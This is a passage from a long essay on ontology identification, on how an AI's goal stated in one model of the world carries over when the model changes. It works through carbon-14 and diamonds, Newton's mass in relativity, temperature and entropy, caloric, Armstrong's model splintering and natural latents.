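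Much of this is undisputed. The tutorial also concludes that people should avoid hand-coded utility functions. Arbital lists ontology identification among the problems more likely to be avoided in practice, for instance if programmers can read changes to the agent's model as fast as they occur. The remaining dispute is whether a learned concept escapes the difficulty.

Large language models seem to escape part of the problem. They learn about diamond from text without anyone defining it for them, and what they learn includes carbon's isotopes as well as diamond's hardness and price. A system that learned this way would have no reason to conclude that its world was a simulation merely because it had learned about nuclei. But an accurate concept of diamond doesn't make diamond the system's goal. Something must still connect the goal to the concept and maintain that connection as the model changes.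 If the system learns the goal from labelled observations, it must also learn to pursue diamonds rather than pictures of them. The commenter accepted that getting agents to care about things in the real world is a problem, but thought the diamond maximiser was a strange way to approach it.

Learning from examples alone does not settle the carbon-14 question either. A participant in the discussion of *Implications of automated ontology identification* argued that if two situations share all the same labelled examples but differ in the right answer to a new case, no method that uses only the examples can be right in both, so a cautious method cannot answer yes to the new case. Labelled photographs of diamonds are compatible with counting carbon-14 and with excluding it. A language model would probably count it, because chemists have already decided to call it carbon and the model has learned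 their answer. For a moral category applied to a case nobody has considered, there may be no such answer to learn.

Getting the clear cases right might be enough. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report from the Alignment Research Center, sets the goal of training systems to answer questions that already have a clear meaning in human terms. If a system models the world as constantly changing fields and someone asks whether this is the chair they sat on a minute ago, it should still answer yes, because the chair's persistence explains why it looks the same. The report acknowledges that there may be no right answer to whether an object assembled atom by atom is a strawberry. It suggests asking about the object's history instead, such as whether it grew on a plant that sprouted from the seed of an earlier strawberry.

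This could work for a system whose task is to keep people safe while they think about the harder questions. But a diamond maximiser would search for whatever scores highest under its definition, so it would probably produce many doubtful cases.

The diamond maximiser may be a harsher test than most. In the debate around *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, a researcher posting as TurnTrout called it a "seriously mistaken subproblem choice". TurnTrout considers an agent that settles on maximising one quantity, such as diamond, to be extremely hard to build and "anti-natural". If that is right, failure to solve the diamond problem is weaker evidence about whether more ordinary systems can keep their goals through a change of ontology. We would still need to decide what a concept covers once its parts become visible.

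### Several problems under one name

Pärnpuu's 2016 philosophy thesis argues that "ontology identification" is an umbrella term for problems that differ in difficulty and need different methods. The easiest changes in the level of detail are those that a bridge law can handle, as in the molecular theory of heat. Cases of multiple realisability are harder. More observations are sometimes enough to group the different realisations correctly, but in other cases the agent must understand the theories involved. Pärnpuu considers incommensurable theories, whose concepts have no logical relation to each other, the hardest case.

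Pärnpuu treats changes of context separately. Suppose a machine drives people to work in order to raise economic growth, and then learns how large the universe is. One car journey achieves practically nothing on that scale, but the machine should keep driving. But a language program that has modelled only letters should take punctuation into account when it discovers it. Pärnpuu suggests simulating whether the wider model makes the original goal easier or harder to achieve, though the agent must still be able to evaluate the goal in both models.

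Social concepts need a different approach, because their content depends on how people speak and behave. A medical system that defines human beings as purely biological organisms could harm patients who have artificial parts. Such a system could learn from people's language and behaviour that the concept of a human being had changed, but it could learn little about undiscovered physics from them.

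The diamond example supports Pärnpuu's main claim. Rebinding "carbon atom" to "nucleus with six protons" takes one bridge law, while carbon-14 is a case of multiple realisability, because different nuclei can play the chemical role of carbon. A method that solves the first problem might not help with the second. Pärnpuu is inclined to expect a unified solution eventually, but recommends that researchers start with the easier problems.

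The ranking is more doubtful. Pärnpuu follows the philosopher Paul Feyerabend in treating the change from Newton's mechanics to Einstein's relativity as incommensurability, and names mass as one of the concepts an agent would have to reinterpret. But Batterman counts the limit from relativity to Newtonian mechanics as regular, which would put at least part of this case among the easiest.

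## Newton's mass and gravity inside relativity

Batterman and Feyerabend were judging different parts of the change from Newton's mechanics to Einstein's. Newton's formulas for energy and momentum follow smoothly from Einstein's at low speeds. Feyerabend was complaining about the word "mass" in those formulas, which may no longer mean what Newton meant by it. An agent with a goal about mass needs accurate numbers and needs to know which quantity they measure.

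### Kinetic energy at low speed

In Newton's mechanics a body of mass m and speed v has kinetic energy ½mv². In special relativity, Einstein's 1905 theory of motion without gravity, the kinetic energy is

E = (γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

and c is the speed of light. The factor γ is 1 for a body at rest and grows without bound as v approaches c. Expanding it in powers of v/c gives

E = ½mv² + (3/8)mv⁴/c² + (5/16)mv⁶/c⁴ + …

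The first term is Newton's, and the second is ¾(v/c)² times as large. The Earth orbits the Sun at about 30 kilometres a second, or one ten-thousandth of the speed of light, so the second term adds about 7.5 parts in a billion. At 0.6c, γ is 1.25 and the kinetic energy is 0.25mc². Newton's formula gives 0.18mc², so the true value is 39% higher. Adding the second term brings the estimate to 0.229mc², and the third brings it to 0.243mc².

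The limit is regular because the ratio of the two energies tends smoothly to 1 as v/c shrinks. Drago (2020), in *From the two notions of paradigm and reduction between theories*, makes the same point about momentum, whose relativistic formula, γmv, can also be expanded in powers of v/c. The comparison has to be between ratios because, as Rosaler notes, nothing would move in a theory where every speed went to zero.

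The limit therefore recovers Newton's predictions and shows how large their errors are, but it doesn't recover everything in relativity. A body at rest has energy mc², which has no counterpart in Newton's mechanics. At the Earth's orbital speed, a body's kinetic energy is only about one part in 200 million of this rest energy. Newton's formulas work anyway because the rest energy usually stays constant, though nuclear reactions release some of it.

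Low speed alone does not guarantee Newtonian behaviour either, and Rosaler gives two counterexamples. Observers who pass each other at a low speed v disagree about the time of an event at distance x by roughly vx/c², which can be large when x is. Two people who pass at five miles an hour disagree by nearly a week about what is happening "now" in the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away.

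The other counterexample is the force between two wires that carry electric currents. The electrons drift at a small fraction of a metre per second. For an observer moving with the electrons in one wire, relativistic contraction gives the positive and negative charges in the other wire slightly different densities, which produces an electrostatic force. Each electron's effect is tiny, but there are around 10²³ of them, so the total is easy to detect. If values behave similarly, a translation that is very slightly wrong about each case could be badly wrong about many cases together, though this is an inference from the physics.

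### What became of mass

Newton's mass is the same for every observer. It is also the ratio of a body's momentum to its velocity, and the ratio of the force on a body to its acceleration. In relativity, no single quantity has all three properties. The table shows which quantity has each property, for a body with a rest mass of 1 kg moving at 0.6c.

| Property of Newton's mass | Relativistic quantity that has it | Value at 0.6c |
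|---|---|---|
| Same for every observer | m | 1 kg |
| Momentum divided by velocity | γm | 1.25 kg |
| Force divided by acceleration, across the direction of motion | γm | 1.25 kg |
| Force divided by acceleration, along the direction of motion | γ³m | 1.95 kg |

Physicists call m the proper mass or rest mass, and γm the relativistic mass. At the Earth's orbital speed they differ by 5 micrograms per kilogram, so Newton had no reason to distinguish them.

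*Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces* (Norton, 2017) sets out the objection that Feyerabend raised in 1962. Feyerabend took classical mass to be a property of a body itself, and relativistic mass to be a relation between the body and a frame of reference, the viewpoint from which its motion is measured. He also held that a theory's principles help determine what its terms mean. Some of Newton's principles contradict relativity, so anyone who accepts relativity must give up those principles and the meanings they helped determine. Defining the exact classical concepts in relativistic terms would require the speed of light to be infinite, but it is finite.

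Thomas Kuhn argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* that the equations derived from relativity for low speeds look like Newton's laws, but the "mass" in them is still Einstein's. Einstein's mass can be converted into energy, whereas Newton's is conserved. Kuhn therefore called the derivation spurious.

If this is right, no bridge law can connect the two concepts exactly. But Newton's mass still has at least two close counterparts in relativity, whereas phlogiston has none in the theory that replaced it. The difficulty is choosing between mass's counterparts.

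In *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973), Hartry Field holds that Newton's word "mass" partially denoted proper mass and partially denoted relativistic mass, so it did not fully denote either. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as a case where there is no fact of the matter about which of two things a term refers to.

We can test a Newtonian sentence about mass by reading "mass" first as relativistic mass and then as proper mass. "The Earth has more mass than the Moon" is true on either reading. "Momentum is mass times velocity" is true only of relativistic mass, and "a body's mass is the same for every observer" is true only of proper mass. Newton's mechanics includes both of these last two sentences, but neither reading makes both true.

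Other philosophers think that Newton's term did have a definite referent. John Earman answered Field in 1977 that there was strong evidence that it denoted proper mass. Rivadulla (2004), in *The Newtonian Limit of Relativity Theory and the Rationality of Theory Change*, agrees, and argues that relativity contains only one kind of mass. A body's energy E and momentum p differ from one frame to another, but every frame gives the same value for

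m = √(E² − p²c²)/c²

On this view, a fast body's extra momentum comes from the geometry of spacetime, and its mass doesn't increase. Einstein recommended using the word "mass" this way in a 1948 letter, and leading physics journals have largely dropped relativistic mass.

Rivadulla's argument refutes the claim that relativity has no intrinsic mass. It is less convincing about what Newton's word "mass" referred to, because modern physicists prefer proper mass for reasons that depend on a spacetime geometry Newton didn't know. In Newton's mechanics, the mass of a pair of bodies is also always the sum of their masses, but proper masses don't always add this way. If two 1 kg bodies move in opposite directions at 0.6c, their momenta cancel and their energies add, so Rivadulla's formula gives the pair a mass of 2.5 kg rather than 2 kg.

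Norton approaches the dispute by asking how close together the possible referents are. If a bag of 5-gram coins weighs 51 grams, it must contain ten coins, because it can't contain 10.2. A small error doesn't matter when the possible answers are far apart. Norton thinks the same reasoning applies to mass. At low speeds, Newton's theory and relativity give the Moon almost the same mass, so he concludes that both describe the same property.

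But mass seems to be a poor example for Norton's purpose. Proper and relativistic mass are almost equal at low speed, so the agreement Norton relies on doesn't determine which of them Newton's "mass" refers to.

Rivat (2025), in *How theoretical terms effectively refer*, proposes judging whether a term refers by whether we can specify its referent within the conditions where its theory is accurate. This looks like the right standard for a goal that people will use only in those conditions. By this standard, Newton's "mass" would probably refer, but Field's question would remain open, because the two quantities agree to within the theory's accuracy throughout those conditions.

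### Gravity as a limit of geometry

Formulas for energy and momentum cover only a small part of relativity. Fletcher (2019), in *On the Reduction of General Relativity to Newtonian Gravitation*, notes that they omit how matter affects the geometry of spacetime. In general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, matter curves spacetime and a falling body follows the straightest path through it. In Newton's theory, spacetime is flat and a force pulls the body off its straight path.

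Stating Newton's theory of gravity as a limit of Einstein's requires describing both in the same terms. In the 1920s Élie Cartan and Kurt Friedrichs rewrote Newton's theory in the geometric style of Einstein's. The result, Newton-Cartan theory, keeps a universal time and treats gravity as the curvature of spacetime. Every model of Newton's theory has a Newton-Cartan counterpart that makes the same predictions.

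Jürgen Ehlers later placed both theories in a single framework, frame theory, with a parameter λ that corresponds to 1/c². *Existence of families of spacetimes with a Newtonian limit* (2009) explains that a positive λ gives general relativity and λ = 0 gives Newton-Cartan theory. Newton-Cartan theory is more general than Newton's own, so recovering Newton's theory requires a further condition, which isolated systems satisfy automatically. *Exactly Soluble Sector of Quantum Gravity* also states that the limit of general relativity is, in general, Newton-Cartan theory rather than Newton's theory on a flat background.

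The limit therefore contains no gravitational force. To get one, we have to separate the curved geometry into a flat background and a force, and there can be more than one way to do this. But the limit does explain why space is flat, which Newton had assumed. An event's light cone marks where light from the event can go. As λ shrinks, the cones open out and flatten into surfaces of simultaneous events, and Malament shows that space on these surfaces must be flat.

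Since the speed of light never changes, it isn't obvious what a shrinking λ has to do with the actual world. Fletcher interprets it by changing the units of length along with λ, so that light has the same speed throughout. A small λ then represents physical conditions in which Newton's theory is a good approximation. For instance, someone who hovers at distance r from a mass M, instead of falling, feels an acceleration of

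a = (GM/r²) / √(1 − R/r)

where G is the gravitational constant and R = 2GM/c² is the radius of a black hole of mass M. The top line is Newton's formula. For the Earth, R is about 9 millimetres, so at the surface the correction is less than one part in a billion. At twice the radius of a black hole, the acceleration is 41% greater than Newton's formula predicts.

### Convergence depends on what one wants preserved

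We need a standard of closeness between spacetimes, which mathematicians call a topology, to say that relativistic spacetimes converge to a Newtonian one. Fletcher's main result is that the theories don't determine this standard. Choosing one means choosing which observable quantities must be nearly right, and a family of spacetimes may converge by one standard but not by another.

The weakest standard Fletcher considers compares measurements at individual points. To see what it misses, suppose that a clock runs normally except during a brief spell just after noon, when it runs fast. In each successive spacetime of a family, the spell is half as long and the clock gains time twice as quickly. At any given moment after noon, the spell is eventually over before that moment arrives, so the clock's rate there converges to normal. Yet the clock always gains the same total amount over the afternoon.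 Every point measurement converges, but the elapsed time does not. (This is a simplified version of Fletcher's example.)

Fletcher therefore recommends requiring uniform agreement over every bounded region, which ensures that elapsed times agree. A stricter standard would require agreement over an entire infinite spacetime. Under the usual version of that standard, no family of relativistic spacetimes has a Newtonian limit, because its members would have to match the Newtonian spacetime exactly outside some bounded region, and the two kinds of geometry differ everywhere. In the thesis *Similarity and Spacetime*, Fletcher concludes that the right standard depends on the purpose of the investigation.

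Some of the mathematics is recent or unfinished. Fletcher conjectures, without proving it, that every Newtonian spacetime is a suitable limit of relativistic ones. *The Newtonian limit of orthonormal frames in metric theories of gravity* (2024) shows how orthonormal frames, which represent an observer's clock and three perpendicular rulers, converge in the Newtonian limit. Researchers had long known how the geometry converges, but according to the paper they had no corresponding result for frames.

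### The sense in which this limit is singular

Some physicists call Newton's spacetime singular, even though the limit for energy is regular. The reason is visible in the formula for the interval s between two events in a spacetime without gravity:

s² = t² − λ(x² + y² + z²)

Here t is the difference in time between the events, and x, y and z are their separations in space. As long as λ is positive, however small, this one formula measures both time and space. At λ = 0 the spatial terms vanish, much as the squared term vanished from the quadratic equation, and space needs a separate measure. Simultaneity changes just as abruptly, because observers in relative motion disagree about which distant events are simultaneous when λ has any positive value, but all agree when λ = 0.

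The limit is therefore regular for a body's energy and singular for the structure of spacetime. Drago accepts the first point but stresses that the meaning of time changes, from a time private to each observer to one shared by all. Drago also reports the physicist Fritz Rohrlich's view that one can derive an older theory's mathematics from its successor but not, in general, the older theory's ontology. The disagreement over whether this limit is singular seems to be mostly about whether one is trying to recover the mathematics or the ontology.

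### Choosing a successor for a goal

None of these authors discusses machines, so applying the case to goals is an inference. Suppose a robot's goal is to maximise the total mass in a depot, and it then replaces Newton's mechanics with relativity. In ordinary conditions it doesn't matter which successor to "mass" it adopts, because the best plan either way is to bring in more goods. Even if relativistic mass counted, accelerating the goods to 30 kilometres a second would add only 5 micrograms per kilogram.

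The choice matters if the robot has a lot of energy available. If relativistic mass counts, the robot should accelerate the matter it already has. For protons in the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, γ is about 7,000, so each one would count as much as 7,000 protons at rest. Whoever sets the goal would also have to specify a frame of reference, because relativistic mass depends on one. If proper mass counts, someone must still decide whether to add up the masses of the parts or use the mass of the whole. Heating a sealed tank of gas makes its molecules move faster in all directions, which slightly increases the proper mass of the whole tank but not that of any molecule.

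Physicists' preference for proper mass does not settle these questions, just as chemists' usage did not settle whether a diamond maximiser should count carbon-14. An owner who wants goods to sell should add up the proper masses of the parts, while someone who wants a projectile that is hard to stop has a reason to choose relativistic mass. Like the corridor robot's utilities, the original goal does not specify which mass was meant. Newton's concept of mass therefore has several successors in relativity. Stuart Armstrong draws a general distinction between concepts like this and others.

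Rebinding "mass" by an automatic rule would be difficult. Kuhn later defined incommensurability more modestly, as the lack of a common language into which both theories could be fully translated. Incommensurability in this sense rules out a translation manual that lists, for each context, which phrases can replace which without changing whether a statement is true. A person can still learn both theories and decide what to do about "mass".

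People can also put off the decision by keeping the robot within conditions where the candidates agree. For the mass of a single body, the limit of those conditions is easy to calculate. Proper and relativistic mass agree to within one part in a million up to about 420 kilometres a second. Nobody has a comparable formula for calculating where candidates for "consent" or "cruelty" stop agreeing.

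## Temperature in a gas of molecules

Unlike relativity, which kept the word "mass", the mechanics of molecules has no word for temperature. Its laws cover only quantities such as position, speed, mass and force, yet a law about temperature can be derived from them with one addition. Nagel's *The Structure of Science* uses this derivation as its main example of reduction.

The law is the ideal gas law, which Nagel calls the Boyle-Charles law. For N molecules at pressure p in a volume V,

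pV = NkT

where T is the absolute temperature in kelvins (300 K is a warm room) and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Nagel assumes that the molecules are perfectly elastic, have equal masses, are far apart compared with their size and exert forces only when they collide. Nagel leaves out most of the steps, but the textbook derivation goes as follows:

1. A molecule of mass m in a cubical box of side L approaches one wall at speed u. When it bounces off, its momentum changes by 2mu.
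2. It travels a distance 2L before it hits the same wall again, so it hits that wall u/2L times a second. Its average force on the wall is 2mu × u/2L, or mu²/L.
3. Adding up the forces of N molecules and dividing by the wall's area L² gives p = Nm⟨u²⟩/V, where ⟨u²⟩ is the average of u².
4. The molecules move equally in all three dimensions, so ⟨u²⟩ is a third of ⟨v²⟩, the average of the full speed squared. Therefore pV = ⅔NE, where E = ½m⟨v²⟩ is the mean kinetic energy of a molecule.

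The last step needs a statistical assumption in addition to Newton's laws. Nagel divides the possible positions and velocities into small cells and assumes that a molecule is equally likely to occupy any of them, within limits set by the total energy.

Temperature has still not appeared. Comparing the two expressions for pV shows what is missing:

E = (3/2)kT

This is the bridge law, which lets us derive the gas law. At 300 K, it implies an average translational kinetic energy of 6.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules per molecule, which for nitrogen means a typical speed of about 517 metres a second.

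### Definition or discovery

Nagel called this equation a postulate ("bridge law" is not Nagel's term, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* notes) and asked what sort of statement it was. The equation doesn't follow from the meaning of "temperature", since people who say their milk is at 10 °C are not talking about molecules. If nothing else connects the kinetic theory to experiment, the postulate works as a definition, because nobody can measure E separately. But physicists can calculate E from other measurements, such as a gas's viscosity, and test whether it is proportional to T. Nagel concluded that whether the postulate is a definition or a testable claim depends on how one sets out the theory.

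Nagel argued that redefining temperature as mean kinetic energy would not remove the need for the postulate. The result would be a different law in the same words, and someone would still have to show that the redefined quantity corresponds to the one thermometers measure. The same argument applies to values, which Nagel does not discuss. Engineers could define "suffering" as some variable in a machine's model, but their results would be about suffering only if a further, testable hypothesis connected that variable to suffering in the ordinary sense.

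A successful reduction wouldn't abolish what it explains either. In a passage Anderson quotes, in *The Reduction of Theories*, Nagel says that finding the physical conditions for headaches would explain them without showing that they are illusory.

Needham (2010), in *Nagel’s analysis of reduction*, objects that having a mean kinetic energy is not enough for a gas to have a temperature, because the gas must also be at equilibrium. For example, a jet of nitrogen molecules flying in parallel at 517 metres a second has the same mean kinetic energy as nitrogen at 300 K, but its temperature is not 300 K. At equilibrium, the number of molecules in a state of energy U is proportional to e^(−U/kT) (the Boltzmann distribution). Needham considers the reduction circular because this formula contains T. The usual derivation gives e^(−βU), with an unknown constant β, and then uses a thermodynamic equation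 to show that β = 1/kT. Needham concludes that the two theories complement each other and that neither reduces to the other.

The charge of circularity seems too strong. One can state the equilibrium condition using β alone, and β = 1/kT is then a bridge law. Needham is right that this bridge law is a premise of the reduction, but Nagel had already said that mechanics needed an extra premise.

### Temperature without moving molecules

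Te Vrugt, Needham and Schmitz (2022) point out in *Is thermodynamics fundamental?* that the textbook equation of temperature with mean molecular kinetic energy is false of many systems. If someone pumps all the air out of a hot oven, the radiation inside still has a temperature, and its energy is proportional to T⁴. Quantum mechanics keeps a crystal's atoms moving even at absolute zero, and in diamond at room temperature their mean kinetic energy is more than twice the textbook value of (3/2)kT. In a system of nuclear spins, where atomic nuclei behave like tiny magnets, the relevant energy depends on which way the nuclei point, not on how fast they move.

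One definition covers all of these. Let W be the number of microscopic arrangements a system could have, given its energy, volume and composition. Its entropy is S = k ln W, and its temperature is given by

1/T = ∂S/∂U

which is the rate at which entropy rises with energy U at fixed volume. If a small amount of energy dU passes from body A to body B, their total entropy changes by

dU (1/T_B − 1/T_A)

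At ordinary temperatures this is positive when A is hotter than B. Higher entropy means vastly more arrangements, so energy almost always flows from the hotter body to the colder one until their temperatures are equal, whatever the bodies are made of.

The definition also yields the old bridge law. The N molecules of a gas have 3N velocity components, so W grows as U^(3N/2). The entropy is then (3N/2)k ln U plus terms that don't depend on energy, and its slope with respect to U is 3Nk/(2U). Setting this equal to 1/T gives U = (3/2)NkT, or (3/2)kT per molecule.

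Norsen (2010), in *Scientific Cumulativity and Conceptual Change*, argues that "temperature" kept its meaning while physicists redefined it twice, first through the kinetic theory and then through entropy. The second definition explained the first and applied where the first could not. Norsen also distinguishes temperature from felt warmth, which also depends on other things. After a winter night outdoors, a metal block feels colder than a wooden one at the same temperature. People could separate temperature from felt warmth only after the invention of thermometers in the early 1600s.

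### Hotter than any positive temperature

The entropy definition has a surprising consequence for spins. Suppose each spin has either a low energy of 0 or a high energy of ε. If a fraction x of them are in the high state, counting the arrangements gives

1/T = (k/ε) ln((1 − x)/x)

| Share of spins in the high state | Temperature, in units of ε/k |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.46 |
| 25% | 0.91 |
| 49% | 25 |
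| 51% | −25 |
| 75% | −0.91 |
| 90% | −0.46 |

The number of arrangements is greatest when half the spins are in each state. Beyond that point, adding energy leaves fewer arrangements, so entropy falls and T is negative. The spins then gain entropy by losing energy, so energy flows from them to any body at a positive temperature, which means they are hotter than that body. An ordinary gas cannot reach a negative temperature because its molecules' kinetic energy has no upper limit.

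*Temperature in and out of equilibrium* (2017) traces the idea of negative temperature to Lars Onsager's work on vortices in fluids and to experiments on nuclear spins by Pound, Ramsey and Purcell. More recent experimenters prepared atoms so that more of them were in high-energy states than in low-energy ones. Some physicists prefer another definition of entropy, under which T stays positive. The review defends the definition used here because it correctly gives the direction in which energy flows.

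This example shows how a machine's goal could fail. Suppose a cooling system's goal is to make the number T as low as possible. This works for a gas, but with spins the system would push slightly more than half of them into the high state, because that gives a large negative T. The spins would then be hotter than any furnace. Stating the goal in terms of −1/T fixes this, because −1/T increases steadily from coldest to hottest. The new variable removes the jump, just as a change of variable did for the quadratic equation whose root went to infinity.

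### Whether local bridge laws are enough

Temperature is multiply realisable, and philosophers disagree about whether this prevents its reduction. Jaegwon Kim argued that a separate bridge law for each kind of system is all we can reasonably ask for. Needham criticises the reduction, but his point that a bridge law can be a one-way conditional supports Kim's approach. For example, the law "if a gas at equilibrium has this mean kinetic energy, it has this temperature" need not cover everything else that has a temperature. John Bickle adds that innumerable arrangements of a single gas have the same mean kinetic energy, and that the reduction is still a textbook success.

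te Vrugt and colleagues reply that Bickle takes for granted that thermodynamics is reducible, which is the point in dispute. They have a better objection to Kim. A box of gas can be in equilibrium with the radiation around it, and the reason is that the two have the same temperature. Separate laws for "gas temperature" and "radiation temperature" leave out this shared property. Kim even held that properties with such varied realisations are unfit to appear in scientific laws, but temperature appears in the laws of thermodynamics.

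This objection succeeds against purely local bridge laws. It is weaker against the entropy definition, which is a single formula and explains why the gas and the radiation stop exchanging energy. The formula also seems to meet a requirement that Butterfield endorses, that a bridge law must not be a long list of unrelated conditions.

te Vrugt and colleagues have a further case in black holes. In general relativity without quantum mechanics, a black hole obeys laws that look like those of thermodynamics. Its area takes the place of entropy and its surface gravity takes the place of temperature. Erik Curiel argues that these really are an entropy and a temperature. If so, there can be a temperature without any microscopic arrangements to count. Other philosophers see only a formal analogy, and actual black holes presumably obey quantum mechanics, so the case is suggestive but not decisive.

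Nobody has a formula for pain that does what the entropy definition does for temperature. A machine might still have an accurate local bridge law for human pain. That law would be adequate for decisions about humans, but it would give the machine no basis for deciding whether an octopus was in pain.

### What else the reduction needs

Counting arrangements requires deciding which differences matter. Physicists coarse-grain, grouping together all the detailed states that agree on a few chosen quantities. Entropy depends on which quantities they choose. Suppose a partition separates half a mole of one isotope of argon from half a mole of another, at the same temperature and pressure. If someone removes the partition and the gases mix, a chemist who distinguishes the isotopes will calculate that entropy rises by 5.8 joules per kelvin, while one who treats them as the same gas will calculate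 no change.

Temperature depends much less on the choice. The isotopes' extra entropy is the same at every energy, so it doesn't affect the slope ∂S/∂U. Halving the size of Nagel's cells multiplies W by a fixed factor, which adds a constant to the entropy and again leaves the slope alone. But some coarse-graining is necessary. If an agent described a gas by the exact position and velocity of every molecule, W would always be 1, the entropy would always be 0, and the formula would give no temperature. The agent would have all the information it needed to calculate the temperature, but only after grouping the states. (Temperature is also a standard example of a natural latent.)

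A gas at equilibrium has a temperature whatever its history, but explaining why hot things cool requires an assumption about the past. Counting the possible arrangements of molecules shows that a half-cooled kettle will very probably be closer to room temperature in ten minutes. But Newton's laws work equally well in reverse, so the same argument implies that the kettle was probably closer to room temperature ten minutes ago, when in fact it was boiling. Physicists therefore assume that the kettle and the room started in a state of low entropy.

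*Theory Reduction* compares the cooling kettle to shuffling a pack of cards that starts with the reds and blacks separated. A full pack has about 5 × 10¹⁴ possible patterns of red and black, and the colours are completely separate in only two of them. A conjuror could memorise one mixed-up order and treat it as special, so whether a state has low entropy depends on how states are grouped, although no observer can choose whether the kettle had boiled.

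The reduction also relies on the gas having many molecules. For N molecules that exchange energy with their surroundings, the mean kinetic energy typically varies by a fraction √(2/(3N)), which is about 8% for 100 molecules and about five parts in a trillion for a litre of air. Unlike the number of molecules, the amount of variation that matters depends on what someone wants to do with the gas.

Needham reports Lawrence Sklar's suggestion that the only reason to make the additional assumptions is that they are supposed to make the reduction possible. This seems wrong about the assumption of a low-entropy past, for which we have independent evidence, such as the memory of having boiled the kettle. It is more plausible for the assumption that all cells are equally probable.

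### What became of caloric

Before the kinetic theory, many scientists thought that heat was a fluid, caloric, which flowed from hot bodies to cold ones and which nothing could create or destroy. The theory gives correct results for mixing. If a body of mass m₁ and specific heat c₁ (the heat that warms one kilogram by one degree) starts at temperature T₁, and a colder body starts at T₂, their final temperature T satisfies

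m₁c₁(T₁ − T) = m₂c₂(T − T₂)

One kilogram of water at 80 °C and two kilograms at 20 °C therefore end up at 40 °C. Modern physics gives the same equation as a special case of the conservation of energy, for when the specific heats are constant and no energy enters or leaves, including as work. Work can warm things without any hot body to supply caloric. About 4,200 joules of stirring warms a kilogram of water by one degree. In 1798 Count Rumford reported that boring a cannon produced heat for as long as the boring went on.

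Caloric theory's calculations for mixing therefore still work within known limits, but the fluid it assumed does not exist. Two quantities have replaced caloric: energy, which stays constant in mixing, and entropy, which passes undiminished through Sadi Carnot's ideal heat engine. A machine with the goal of storing caloric could store either one instead. The old theory's success with mixing would not show which one the machine's owner wanted, or whether the owner would still want either after learning that there was no fluid.

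### When one litre of gas becomes several

The ideal gas law treats all gases alike. Van der Waals's equation corrects it for n moles of a particular gas:

(p + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT

Here R is k multiplied by the number of molecules in a mole. The constant b allows for the space the molecules occupy, and a for the attraction between them. Both differ from gas to gas. One mole in a one-litre tank at 300 K has these pressures:

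| Gas | Pressure in bars |
|---|---|
| Any gas, by the ideal law | 24.9 |
| Helium | 25.5 |
| Nitrogen | 24.6 |
| Carbon dioxide | 22.4 |

A single state in the old model, "a litre of gas" at a given temperature and density, corresponds to several states in the new one. Armstrong's *Generalised models* uses this example to illustrate a formal account of model splintering, in which a change of model leaves a goal's terms without a clear meaning.

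Armstrong writes a model as M = (F, E, Q). F is its set of features, which for an ideal gas are pressure, volume, temperature and amount. E is the set of environments where the model is reasonably accurate. Q gives conditional probabilities, such as the probability of a certain pressure given the other three features. A new model M* = (F*, E*, Q*) adds a feature that distinguishes the gases. A map q takes new environments to old ones by forgetting this feature. It must reach every old environment, but it need not apply to every new one, because M* may also cover conditions where the old model failed. Armstrong then expresses the new model's probabilities in the old terms:

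Q₀*(A | B) = Q*(q⁻¹(A) | q⁻¹(B))

where q⁻¹(A) contains every new environment that q sends to A. M* is a refinement of M if Q₀* is at least as good as Q. Suppose half the tanks in a warehouse contain nitrogen and half carbon dioxide, all at the density and temperature in the table. The ideal law predicts 24.9 bars for every tank, while Q₀* gives even chances of 24.6 and 22.4.

A goal R on the old model carries over to the new one as any R* for which R*(e) = R(q(e)) wherever q applies. Armstrong calls R* a refactoring of R, and the goal splinters if it has no single natural refactoring. A new feature does not splinter every goal, and a goal about the volume of the tanks would carry over unchanged. But the goal of putting as much gas as possible into each tank (not Armstrong's example) does splinter. Under the ideal gas law, pressure at a fixed volume and temperature is proportional to the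 number of molecules, so the goal could refer to either. In dense gases, the two are no longer proportional. A supplier of breathing gas wants more molecules, while an engineer testing whether the tanks burst wants more pressure. By the same standard, Armstrong says that special relativity splinters Newton's "total rest mass".

Unlike de Blanc's method, this account provides a signal that the machine should stop and ask people what they meant, or at least act cautiously. The signal is only as reliable as the definition of "natural", which Armstrong explains loosely in terms of simplicity. Without the restriction to natural refactorings, nearly every goal would splinter, because one can always invent a refactoring that makes an arbitrary exception for one object. Armstrong also leaves open how to weigh accuracy against simplicity when judging whether Q₀* is as good as Q. Armstrong's later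 slides list improvements to Q among the things not yet integrated into a more abstract version of the formalism.

In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong places all such changes on a continuum. It runs from repainting a car, which is obviously still a car afterwards, to extreme changes of ontology, where it may be quite unclear what to do. His example of a moral concept that has already splintered is honour. People in many societies regarded it as one definite thing, but it now looks like a loose collection that includes reputation, personal integrity, chastity and a readiness to take revenge. He expects happiness to splinter in the same way, and thinks people will have to choose which of its features to keep.

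## Two agents that predict the same data with different variables

De Blanc's method searches for a map between two models, and Armstrong's account of splintering takes the map q as given. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when such a map is certain to exist, whatever variables the other model uses. They answer with a theorem about two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about some data but explain it with different variables.

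Latent variables are quantities that a model does not observe but uses to explain what it observes. In a toy example from *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, Alice explains a series of numbers as rolls of one biased die, while Bob models the same numbers with a large, complicated neural network. Both give the same odds on the next number, but Bob's network need not contain a latent variable for the die's bias. In general, two models can make all the same predictions and have nothing in common internally.

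### Mediation and redundancy

The theorem concerns two observables, X₁ and X₂, which could be two regions of space or the same region at two times. Alice and Bob must agree on how to divide the data into X₁ and X₂, and on the probability of every combination of values. Each agent's latent variable Λ must also explain everything that connects the two observables. Wentworth and Lorell call this condition mediation:

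P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ)

Someone who already knew Λ would learn nothing about X₂ by looking at X₁. The bias of a die, for example, mediates between two sets of rolls, because past rolls help predict future ones only by revealing the bias.

The other condition is redundancy. A variable is redundant over the observables if one can work it out from either of them alone:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

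The colour of a bicycle is redundant over small patches of a photograph of it, since any patch is enough to show the colour.

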